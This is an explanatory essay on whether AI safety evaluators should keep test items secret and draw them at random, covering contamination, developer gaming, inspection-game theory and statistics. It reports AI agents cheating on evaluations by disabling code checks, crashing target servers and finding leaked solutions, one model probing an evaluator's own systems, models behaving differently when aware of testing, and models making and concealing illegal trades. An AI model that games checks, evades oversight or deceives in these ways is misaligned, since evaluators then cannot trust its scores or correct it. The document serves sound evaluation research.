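# Should AI safety evaluators keep their test distributions secret and randomized?

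## What an evaluator can hide, and from whom

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, or would. The evaluator gives the model tasks, scores its responses, and infers from the score how the model will behave elsewhere. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Others measure propensity, which is how likely the model is to behave a certain way when it has the choice, or test the safeguards that a developer has put around it. Publishing the tasks makes it easier for outsiders to judge whether they are sensible, but a good score proves little once everyone has seen them. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much of a test to reveal, and whether to choose the tasks at random.

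Developers test their own models, during training and before release. Governments have set up institutes to test models from outside. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and nine countries and the European Union now share methods through an international network. Independent evaluators include the non-profit METR and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for developers and also ranks models on private tests. These organisations want different things from a test. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a high ranking brings a developer customers and investors. People who build tests want others to adopt and trust their tests.

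Evaluation results can have serious consequences. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump told US agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers who join the voluntary scheme then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government has also intervened more directly, requiring the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

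A developer that would rather avoid the government's designation has a reason to hope for a low score on a test of this kind, whereas a developer that wants to top a coding leaderboard hopes for a high one.

### The parts of a test

Suppose an institute wants to know how well a model can break into computer systems. Its staff write 1,000 small break-in exercises and pick 100 at random for each model. An item is one exercise together with the answer or rule that determines whether the model succeeded. The test distribution is the pool of 1,000 items together with the probability that the staff use each one, here one in ten. The draw is the 100 items they pick for one evaluation. A hidden set is a set of items that the staff withhold from developers and the public and use to score models.

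The institute can publish or withhold each of these separately. It can release the questions but keep the answer keys secret. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists this among the ways to keep test material out of training data. The institute can also conceal the scoring rule, which covers how a grader compares an output with the key, how the item scores combine into one figure, and what figure counts as a pass. It can conceal the timing, so that a developer does not know when or how often the test will come. It can conceal the purpose, for instance by presenting the test to the model as ordinary work.

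An evaluator can sometimes keep developers from learning its decision by not making it yet. Truong and colleagues take this point from the economists Bernheim and Whinston, who studied contracts that deliberately leave some terms open. If an evaluator fixes a pass mark and conceals it, a developer can try to guess the number and aim just above it. If the evaluator instead announces that it will choose the pass mark later, the developer can only guess how it will choose.

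Truong and colleagues want evaluators to keep a test's content private and make its design public. The content is the items, the answer keys, the rule that matches outputs to keys, and the formula that turns item scores into a total. The design is what the test is meant to measure, along with the evidence that its scores measure it. They follow the example of the SAT, the American college admission test, whose owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes the specifications and long-run studies of how well scores predict college grades.

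The division between design and content is not entirely clean. Truong and colleagues' definitions count scoring as content, yet they list "scoring criteria" among the things a transparent design reveals. Their definition seems the better guide, because a known scoring formula can be targeted whatever the questions are. The test distribution is harder to place. Explaining what a test measures requires some description of the exercise pool, such as how many exercises involve websites or encryption and how much time each allows. Publishing the design therefore reveals the distribution in rough outline, and an evaluator who accepts the division must still decide how much detail to publish.

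### Hidden from whom

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes between the general public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developer, who may need detailed findings to fix a fault. It recommends that evaluators be open by default and withhold three kinds of material: datasets with dangerous contents, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and test sets that could end up in training data. Who must not see the material depends on why it is withheld. A recipe for a weapon has to be kept from criminals but may well be appropriate to share with the developer, who is the main party that must not see a test set.

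In safety testing, an evaluator can also hide the test from the model itself. A developer can know exactly what a test contains without revealing any of it to the model. The reverse also happens, when a model's training data includes test questions that nobody at the company has looked at.

The American scheme shows how an evaluator can withhold information from one audience while sharing much of it with another. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, contrasts the scheme's classified benchmarking with the public criteria that the European Union's AI Act uses to sort systems by risk. The administration finished the wider testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents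 to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), and the executive order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The companies may not know the test questions, since they reviewed a draft framework rather than a set of test items. But the firms whose models the scheme covers still know more about it than the public, which has no model to train.

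The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does nearly the opposite in a programme that began in July 2026. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment. The developers never see the items, but NIST intends to publish the task, the metric, the scores and their uncertainty under each model's name.

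### Secrecy and randomization

Secrecy and randomization are separate choices, although people often recommend them together. An evaluator can keep a fixed list of questions secret, or draw questions at random using published rules. Since a test can be secret or public, and fixed or random, there are four kinds of test.

| | The same list for every model | A fresh draw for each test |
|---|---|---|
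| **Public pool or generator** | HELM: a Stanford benchmark whose prompts and scoring anyone can read | Chatbot Arena: a public procedure with prompts that nobody can predict |
| **Hidden pool** | NIST's face recognition tests: one sequestered dataset for all vendors | PeerBench: questions from an encrypted reserve, secret until the test runs |

Three of the examples come from the case studies in Truong and colleagues. Chatbot Arena fits its cell only loosely because its "generator" is its visitors, who type whatever they like and vote on the answers of two anonymous models. PeerBench is a prototype, which *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a supervised exam for AI, with a share of the questions retired after every round.

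Suppose a model can solve half of the institute's 1,000 exercises, and always solves an exercise on which its developer has trained it. If the institute uses a fixed, public list of 100, the developer trains on the list and the score rises from 50 to 100. If the fixed list is hidden, the score stays at 50 until the list leaks, then rises to 100. If the institute instead draws a new random 100 from the hidden pool of 1,000 for each test, and 100 exercises in the pool have leaked, the draw will include about ten of them. The model solves those ten and half of the other 90, so it scores about 55. But if the institute publishes the whole pool, a developer can train on all 1,000 exercises, and a random draw gives no protection.

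A pool of test questions can be public if it is large enough. A program that generates multiplication problems from two random six-digit numbers has 810 billion possible questions (900,000 choices for each number), so its author can publish all the code. A developer who trains a model to do well across that whole pool has taught it to multiply, which is the skill the test measures. Few dangerous capabilities can be tested with questions generated this way.

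Drawing test items at random lets an evaluator use a model's average score on those items to estimate its average over the whole distribution, weighted by each item's probability. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which implies with 95% confidence that its rate on similar questions lies between 74% and 89%. That inference is valid only if the draw had no influence on the model. If the developer trained on those 100 questions, the score measures performance on those questions only. The draw therefore has to stay secret until the developer can no longer change the model. Truong and colleagues put the same condition in game-theoretic terms: once the developer knows the test set, the score is no longer random from the developer's point of view.

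An evaluator can also randomize other parts of a test, such as its date. It can announce two sets of scoring weights and choose between them at random, a scheme that Truong and colleagues borrow from the economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer.

### Four ways to game a test

Gaming means raising a test result without improving the property that the test is meant to measure. A company can do this unintentionally. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of internet text, which can include published test items or close copies of them. This is called contamination. Evaluators sometimes put "canary strings", unusual runs of characters, in published test files to help detect it, but ISED still considers it difficult to keep anything public out of training sets. People suspected contamination early on with GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces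 and none out of ten recent ones.

A developer can also game a test deliberately by training on its items, on paraphrases of them, or on synthetic questions generated from a released test set. In a safety test, this might mean teaching a model to refuse the hundred harmful requests on a known list while it still answers others. Some deliberate gaming doesn't require seeing or predicting the questions. Truong and colleagues report that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest.

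The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result, whether or not it says so.

Finally, a model that works as an agent, with tools and perhaps an internet connection, can look for the answers during the test. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched their centre's old test records for cheating and found two forms. In what they call solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives the solution away. Cybench, for example, is a public set of 40 hacking exercises in which the model must find a hidden string of text. CAISI identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved one with the help of online material. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. Some agents switched off the checks their code was supposed to pass, and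 others crashed a server they were supposed to break into by a particular route.

Cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the Cybench records and at least 4.8% of those on an internal CAISI benchmark, where it involved crashing the server. Crashing the server requires no prior knowledge of the questions.

Those percentages count only successful attempts, and attempts are more widespread. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for cheating attempted it at least some of the time on AISI's hacking tests. In one test, which was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

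### The argument in five premises

The case for secret, randomized testing rests on five claims:

1. Developers and models game the tests that they know.
2. Random testing deters gaming, or detects it, better than announced testing does.
3. Evaluators can keep the secret.
4. Hiding the items also stops a model from behaving specially under test.
5. The costs of secrecy and randomness are smaller than the gain.

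If all five claims hold, evaluators should keep their test distributions secret and draw from them at random. Some people who favour hidden tests need only part of this argument. Wohnig and colleagues want secret questions, but they would release retired ones for research and keep open benchmarks as well. Truong and colleagues want the test content to be private and changing but the design to be public, and they acknowledge theoretical work in which opacity backfires. Evaluators need the fourth claim if they worry that a model will behave well just for the test, but not if they care only about contamination, because memorised answers don't help with questions the model hasn't seen.

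If an evaluator's secret leaks, outsiders still can't check its work, but the secrecy no longer protects the test. How hard the secret is to keep depends on what it is. If an institute publishes a million exercises and conceals only which hundred it will use tomorrow, it has to keep the secret for a day. If it conceals the whole pool, it has to keep the secret for as long as it uses the test, even as it examines more models and staff leave.

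## How much known questions inflate scores

The case for secret testing begins with the claim that developers and models game the tests they know. Researchers have checked one form of this, contamination, in two ways. Some deliberately train a model on a test and measure how much its score rises. This establishes cause and effect, but it is expensive, so they have done it only with small models. Others compare finished models' scores on old, public questions with their scores on new ones. This covers the models people use, but a gap between the scores can have causes other than contamination. Most of the evidence comes from tests of ability, especially mathematics.

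### How questions get into training data

The web crawlers that collect training text pick up published tests and related material. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists paraphrased questions, fragments of solutions, discussions, and synthetic questions that resemble the originals. A model can also be exposed to a test indirectly, if its developer trains it on the output of another model that had seen the questions.

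Developers sometimes train models on benchmark material on purpose. Many benchmarks come in two parts, a training set for practice and a test set for scoring. OpenAI mixed the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, into GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematics, and disclosed this in its technical report. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who point this out in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, find the practice acceptable but object that many developers don't disclose it, so readers can't tell which models were trained this way. Training on the test set itself is different, because the score is then a poor measure of how the model would do on new questions.

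Developers usually try to filter test questions out of the training data, commonly by deleting any document that shares too long a run of words with a test question. Suppose a test asks: "A baker sells 12 loaves an hour for 8 hours a day. How many does she sell in five days?" A website has this version: "Every hour a bakery sells a dozen loaves. It opens eight hours a day, five days a week. What are its weekly sales?" The longest run of words they share is "hours a day", so the filter keeps the page and the model trains on the question. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4.

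A test can also lose its value even if none of its questions have leaked. Angulo and colleagues describe a private clinical genomics test built from published case reports. A model that has read the reports can recall the answers. A forecasting question tests memory if the event happened before the developer collected the training data. And a model may have practised so many word problems of one type that it does well on new ones, but fails when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Hiding the questions prevents none of these problems. Angulo and colleagues name cybersecurity among the fields where this is hard to avoid, because test writers there need answers that are already documented. If an institute builds a secret hacking exercise around a known software flaw, the model may already have read about the flaw.

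### Training on the test deliberately

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, ran the most direct experiment. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions, to ordinary web text. They then trained separate models from scratch on each mixture, in five sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters.

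Models that had never seen the test solved almost none of it. Training on up to ten copies of the test made little difference to the score, but at around 100 copies the score jumped to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

None of these models had learned any mathematics. When the researchers changed only the wording of the problems or only the numbers, the scores fell back to zero or a few hundredths of a percentage point.

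The biggest model in the study trained on about 6.9 billion tokens (pieces of words), and 100 copies of the test made up about 140 million of these, or 2%. A stray copy of a benchmark would be a far smaller share of a leading model's training data. But Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the text of the correct solutions. Even with only one copy in the training data, almost all the models did better on this measure than an uncontaminated model could with unlimited computing power, if the trend they fitted to their own small models continues that far. So a model can have partly memorised a test well before it gets more answers right.

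Further training on fresh text after contamination diluted the effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems helped the clean models to predict the test solutions but made the heavily contaminated ones worse at it, apparently because they forgot what they had memorised. Scores also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0, where the model always chooses the likeliest token, to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A model that is reciting a solution has to get every step right, and one odd word can make it fail. For the same reason, memorisation usually helped less on problems with long solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that testing at high temperatures can help evaluators to distinguish memory from skill.

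Models of this size can't do competition mathematics, so all their gains came from memory. A capable model has less to gain from memorising the answers, at most five points if it can already solve 95% of the test. It may also learn a method from a leaked solution and apply it elsewhere, in which case contamination improves the ability the test measures. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show how memory and reasoning would interact in a leading model.

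### Comparing old questions with new ones

Outsiders rarely know what a finished model trained on, so they have to infer it. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the questions in GSM8K and MATH, then measured how much better each of 31 open models predicted the original wording than the paraphrase. A model that predicts the original much better has probably seen it. To cancel out any oddities in ChatGPT's style, they compared the results for the practice questions with those for the test questions. About half of the models appeared to have trained on the practice questions. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every passage they tried from 223 of GSM8K's practice questions and from 25 of MATH's test questions.

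People who favour hidden tests often cite this result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), for instance, calls it strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of the models. However, that figure mainly reflects exposure to practice questions, which their publishers released for training. Xu and colleagues' method can also miss the worst cases, because a model that has seen both parts of a benchmark equally often will show no difference between them. And the method detects exposure without showing how many points it added to a model's score.

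Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured the points. At Scale AI, they commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems published in 2021, and called the result GSM1k. Human annotators wrote every problem without help from a language model. The researchers then checked that the new problems were as hard as the old ones:

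- Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.
- Two language models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both.

The most affected models scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did better on the old set. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues think ability is the more likely explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family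 without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models with large gaps could do some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

Memorisation explained only part of the gap. The correlation between how readily a model reproduced GSM8K's text and how much it lost on the new problems was only 0.36. The Llemma models had no noticeable gap, even though their developers reported that the training data included a few GSM8K questions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but showed little sign of having memorised the text. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the right steps reached Math-Shepherd through the grader. They also suggest that some developers collect training data that resembles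 the benchmark, or choose whichever version of a model scores best on it. Developers can do both without training on any test questions. Hiding the questions would at least stop them from choosing versions that way, because they couldn't run the test themselves.

Later comparisons report much bigger gaps, but they are harder to interpret. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ArxivRoll, which makes new questions every six months from recent scientific preprints and publishes them after use. A model must put a passage's shuffled sentences back in order, choose which sentences fill the gaps in a passage, or choose which passage comes next. The researchers compute a "rugged score" from the difference between a model's public and private results, divided by their sum. A model that got 50% on every public benchmark and 30% on every private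 one would have a rugged score of 1. The 14 models they list range from 0.48 to 1.41, with the highest scores in the Qwen and Phi families.

The public and private tests measure different skills, since putting sentences in order is unlike answering a physics question. Qwen2.5-72B, a large model, scored about 18% to 22% on the ordering task, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. A smaller model from the same family did better. Liang and colleagues also cut off each answer after 50 tokens, which is barely enough for a reasoning model to start reasoning, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 1% and 4%. A model that does worse than chance is probably failing to give its answer in the required form. Some of the gap that Liang and colleagues attribute to overestimation must come from this, and their design can't show how much.

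Song and colleagues looked for contamination without writing any new questions. They gave 12 models the same 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark, but the answering model never saw the original question. In the clean condition, another copy of the model passed the question on as fully as it could. In the noisy condition, between one and nine copies each deleted some information, reworded the rest and added irrelevant material. Noise should make the questions harder, but 5 of the 12 models beat their own clean score with one noisy copy, and 10 did with eight copies. One model gained 26 percentage points. Song and colleagues conclude that the scrambled fragments together triggered recall of questions from the models' training data.

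The scores may have risen for a simpler reason than memory. The researchers compared up to nine noisy versions of a question with one clean version. If each noisy version drops different details, nine together may preserve more than a single version does. Rewriting a question may also introduce part of the answer. The researchers prohibited giving the answer in the clean version, but they mention no such instruction for the noisy ones. They could test this explanation by using nine clean versions, or by repeating the experiment with questions that no model could have seen, where memory couldn't explain a rise in scores.

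### Reused tests that kept their rankings

Researchers worried about overused tests before language models became popular. For about a decade, they had compared image classifiers on the same two sets of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and adjusted their designs to do better on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

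The models' ranking hardly changed, however. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had spent years fitting models to the old test pictures. Each additional point on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new pictures were a little harder, not because the old ones had been reused.

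Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a larger sample. Contestants can submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking comes from separate, private test data that the organisers use only once. Roelofs (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings across 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies competitions with large average differences between public and private scores, and warns that contestants can easily fit their entries to a public leaderboard.

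These findings are compatible with the ones on language models, because the developers had learned different amounts about the test. If a Kaggle contestant's score is the number of correct answers to 1,000 four-option questions, each submission reveals at most 10 bits of information, whereas the answer key contains 2,000. The contestant would need at least 200 submissions to reconstruct the key, and in practice many more. The ImageNet researchers had the test pictures and labels, but they normally used them to choose between designs and trained their models on other pictures. A language model is trained on the whole answer key if its training data includes the questions and solutions. An evaluator that hides its questions and reports only a total score is in roughly the same position as a Kaggle organiser, so the Kaggle results suggest that it can reuse a hidden set quite often before developers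 learn to exploit it.

How much inflation matters also depends on what the evaluator uses the score for. The top classifier on the old ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new one. The old test was still good enough for finding a good classifier, but it would have misled someone who needed to know whether that classifier was more than 75% accurate. Safety evaluators often compare a model with a threshold, so inflated scores can mislead them in the same way. Rankings are also less reliable for language models, because contamination raises some models' scores and not others. In the GSM1k study, a model from the Phi family could score higher than a rival on the old problems and lower on the new ones.

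### Testing for a gap

An evaluator can look for contamination by running a model on both a public set and a hidden set. Suppose that a model gets 85% on 1,000 public items and 78% on 1,000 hidden items of the same difficulty. The gap is 7 points. Some difference would arise by chance, because each set is only a sample. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017,

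or about 1.7 percentage points. Dividing 7 by 1.7 gives a z-score of about 4. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 20,000 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 3.6 to 10.4 points.

Small tests can't distinguish a 7-point gap between two sets of items from chance. With 100 items in each set, the standard error is 5.5 points and the gap has a z-score of only 1.3. For the gap to pass the usual 95% threshold, the evaluator needs about 235 items in each set, and more if the items come in groups that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Many safety tests are smaller than that, including Cybench, which has 40 exercises.

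A z-score of 4 rules out chance, but not the possibility that the hidden items are harder. If they are 3 points harder, the remaining gap is 4 points and the z-score drops to 2.3. Small differences in how people select test items can have large effects, as the ImageNet case shows. Recht and colleagues matched their new pictures to the old ones using human judgements of how well each picture fitted its label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) collected these judgements again and corrected for a statistical bias in the matching, which left only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

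Differences in answer format or grading can also produce a gap, as in ArxivRoll. So can selecting the best of many versions of a model, which is gaming but not contamination. Suppose a developer tries 27 equally good versions on the 1,000 public items and submits the one that scores highest, much as Meta did with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, luck alone will raise the public score by about 2 points, and the advantage will disappear on the hidden items.

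The best way to rule out a difference in difficulty between published and hidden items is to write them all first and then choose at random which to publish. Any remaining difference would then be due to chance, which the standard error covers. Recht and colleagues describe this as the ideal, with one half kept hidden for several years, but knew of no one who had done it for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. An evaluator who has to write the hidden items later can follow Zhang and colleagues and test both sets on models too old to have been trained on either.

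A model can score the same on known and hidden questions even if it saw the known ones in training. The hidden questions may have leaked too, the model may have practised that type of question so heavily that it does well on both sets, or it may be strong enough to solve nearly everything.

### When a known prompt makes a model look worse

On an ability test, memorised text usually contains the right answer, so contamination raises the score. If the test measures a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, the inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

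Tests of behaviour are less predictable, because published material about them may contain examples of the wrong behaviour. In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, Libert and Henselmans (2026) of the Aithos Foundation studied a well-known prompt that tests whether a model will take part in insider trading. Scheurer and colleagues published the prompt in November 2023 and reported that GPT-4 often made the illegal trade and then hid its reason. Libert and Henselmans wrote 200 variants with the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran each variant 100 times on every model and counted how often the model made the trade.

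In Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, Llama 3.3 made the prohibited trade in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, but in only about 1% with much shorter variants. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with the shorter variants. Claude Sonnet 4 never made it. An evaluator who used only the published prompt would have concluded that Llama 3.3 nearly always breaks the rule.

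Libert and Henselmans suspect that the models had seen the prompt in training and that this made them more likely to misbehave. Both models were trained on data from after the prompt was published. That data may have included accounts of GPT-4 making the trade, which the models then imitated. The original researchers had put a canary string in their dataset to keep it out of training, but a canary only works if developers filter for it and everyone who copies the prompt copies the string too.

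The evidence for contamination is weaker than the title of Aithos' forum post, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, suggests. Claude Haiku 3 and several other models also misbehaved most on the published prompt and variants of similar length, and Aithos accepts that some of these models finished training before the prompt came out. It explains the results for these earlier models by saying that the prompt happens to be very good at provoking the behaviour, which would not be surprising, since researchers tend to publish the prompts that work. The same explanation could apply to the newer models. Qwen 3 failed about as often on reworded prompts of similar length as on the original, whereas in the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, rewording a problem removed the benefit of having memorised it. The cause may be the prompt's length, or some detail that the much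 shorter versions leave out. The post calls it an open question.

Libert and Henselmans could separate the two explanations by training two copies of a model, one with the prompt in its data and one without, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for mathematics. Until someone does, evaluators can't correct a result on a famous safety prompt by subtracting a standard amount, because even the direction of the error is uncertain. They can instead write many new versions of the scenario, of different lengths, and report how widely the results vary.

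## Inspection games: why and how often to test at random

Known questions can inflate a model's score, but that alone doesn't show that random testing would stop developers from exploiting them. The argument that it would comes mainly from game theory. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee obeys a rule it would gain by breaking.

Mathematicians began to study these games in the early 1960s, for arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers a treaty that bans nuclear tests, under which instruments record many tremors that might come from a bomb, but inspectors may investigate only a fixed number. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), later models added measurement error because inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to account for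 stocks of nuclear material that nobody can weigh exactly. The standard survey, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), also covers auditing, insurance and pollution.

### Why neither side can be predictable

Suppose an institute chooses whether to test a developer's model, and the developer chooses whether to obey a rule, such as keeping test material out of training or keeping a safeguard working after release. If the institute always tests, the developer obeys. But if the developer always obeys, testing wastes money, so the institute stops. The developer then breaks the rule, and the institute starts testing again. Whatever fixed choices the two make, one of them would do better by switching.

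The only stable outcome is for both players to use mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) compare this to a penalty kick in football, where a player who always shoots left will soon face a goalkeeper who always dives left.

Let the developer's payoff from obeying be zero. It gains g if it breaks the rule and gets away with it, and loses b if the institute catches it. The institute tests with probability p, and a test reveals a violation with probability d. The chance of catching a violation is therefore pd, and a developer that breaks the rule expects

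(1 − pd)g − pdb = g − pd(g + b).

Violation stops paying when this falls to zero, at

p = g / (d(g + b)).

If g = 1, b = 4 and d = 0.8, then p = 0.25, so the institute needs to test a quarter of the time.

The developer's probability of breaking the rule depends on the institute's costs. Suppose a test costs c, and the institute loses L from each violation it misses. If the developer breaks the rule with probability q, a test saves qdL on average. The institute has no reason to prefer testing to not testing when this equals the cost, at

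q = c / (dL).

If c is 1 and L is 20, q is 0.0625, or about 6%. The institute can't lower q by testing more than a quarter of the time, because the developer would then stop violating and the extra tests would no longer be worth running. An institute that can commit in advance to a testing rate can do better. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) is an early analysis of this possibility.

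No testing rate can exceed 1, so random testing can deter violations only if d, the chance that a test reveals a violation, is at least g/(g + b), which is 0.2 in this example. If d is lower, a developer will break the rule even if it knows that the institute will test every time. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for states that have signed an arms treaty.

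Dresher's game adds time. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler who can see each inspection as it happens. Suppose the inspector can make one inspection a year. If she uses it in January, the smuggler is safe for the next eleven months, and if she always waits until December, he is safe until then. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a formula for the best schedule. If the penalty is as large as the gain, she should inspect in January with probability 1/13. If she hasn't yet inspected, she should do so in February with probability 1/12, in March with probability 1/11, and so on up to 1/3 in November, and with certainty in December. Each month then has a 1/13 chance of an inspection, except December, which has 2/13. Von Stengel also proves that the schedule is the same however many crimes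 the smuggler is planning, so the inspector doesn't need to know what she has already missed.

One inspection a year isn't enough to deter this smuggler, who gets through in January 12 times out of 13. But the game assumes that an inspection catches only a crime committed in the same month. A developer that trains on test questions in January still has a contaminated model in June, so a single test can catch the contamination months later.

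### Harsher penalties and fewer tests

The formula for q doesn't contain the penalty. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the testing rate falls from 25% to 12.5%, but developers still break the rule about 6% of the time. A harsher penalty makes violations less attractive, so the institute cuts back on testing until they are as attractive as before. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concludes that a government that wants less crime should change the payoffs of the police. For an evaluator, this means making tests cheaper (halving the cost of a test halves the violation rate), making them better at finding faults, or giving the institute more to lose when it misses one.

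The result depends on who receives the penalty. Avenhaus models ticket inspections on public transport in Munich, where the transport association keeps the fines. In his equilibrium, the share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a bigger fine does reduce fare dodging.

People in laboratories also respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play 30 rounds of a game in which some could steal from each other and others could pay to inspect them. A theft brought 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the inspection rate should have been 83% with the low penalty and 20% with the high one, and the theft rate should have been 50% with both. The high penalty reduced inspections less than predicted, and it also reduced thefts. Rauhut and Junker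 conclude that punishment works because people don't reason as far ahead as the theory assumes. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) also found that fines deterred violations in an inspection experiment.

AI developers have more time to calculate than participants in laboratory experiments. But a public institute with a fixed annual budget is unlikely to cut its testing as soon as violations become rarer, so a harsher penalty could deter developers for years before the effect wore off, if it ever did.

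### How many items a test needs

The detection probability d depends on how many items the evaluator uses and how often the model fails. If a model fails on a share r of the test distribution, the chance that n randomly drawn items include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

With 300 items, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 items, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 1,000. The evaluator needs about 1,600 items for an 80% chance of seeing the rarer failure, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

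The developer cares only about the product pd, which has to reach 0.2 in the example. An institute can achieve this by testing a quarter of all models with a detection probability of 80%, or all of them with a detection probability of 20%. If the failure occurs once in 1,000 items, the first option takes about 1,600 items per tested model, or an average of 400 across all models. The second takes about 223 items per model. Small, frequent tests use fewer items overall because each additional item in a test adds less to the chance of detection than the one before.

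Other considerations can favour rarer, larger tests. Each test takes some work regardless of its size, such as arranging access to the model. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives an example from nuclear inspection in which a site has 100 seals and the inspectors want to discover tampering within two quarters on average. They can visit once a year and check 84 seals, twice and check 50 each time, or three times and check 46 each time. A single visit needs the fewest checks in total and the least travel.

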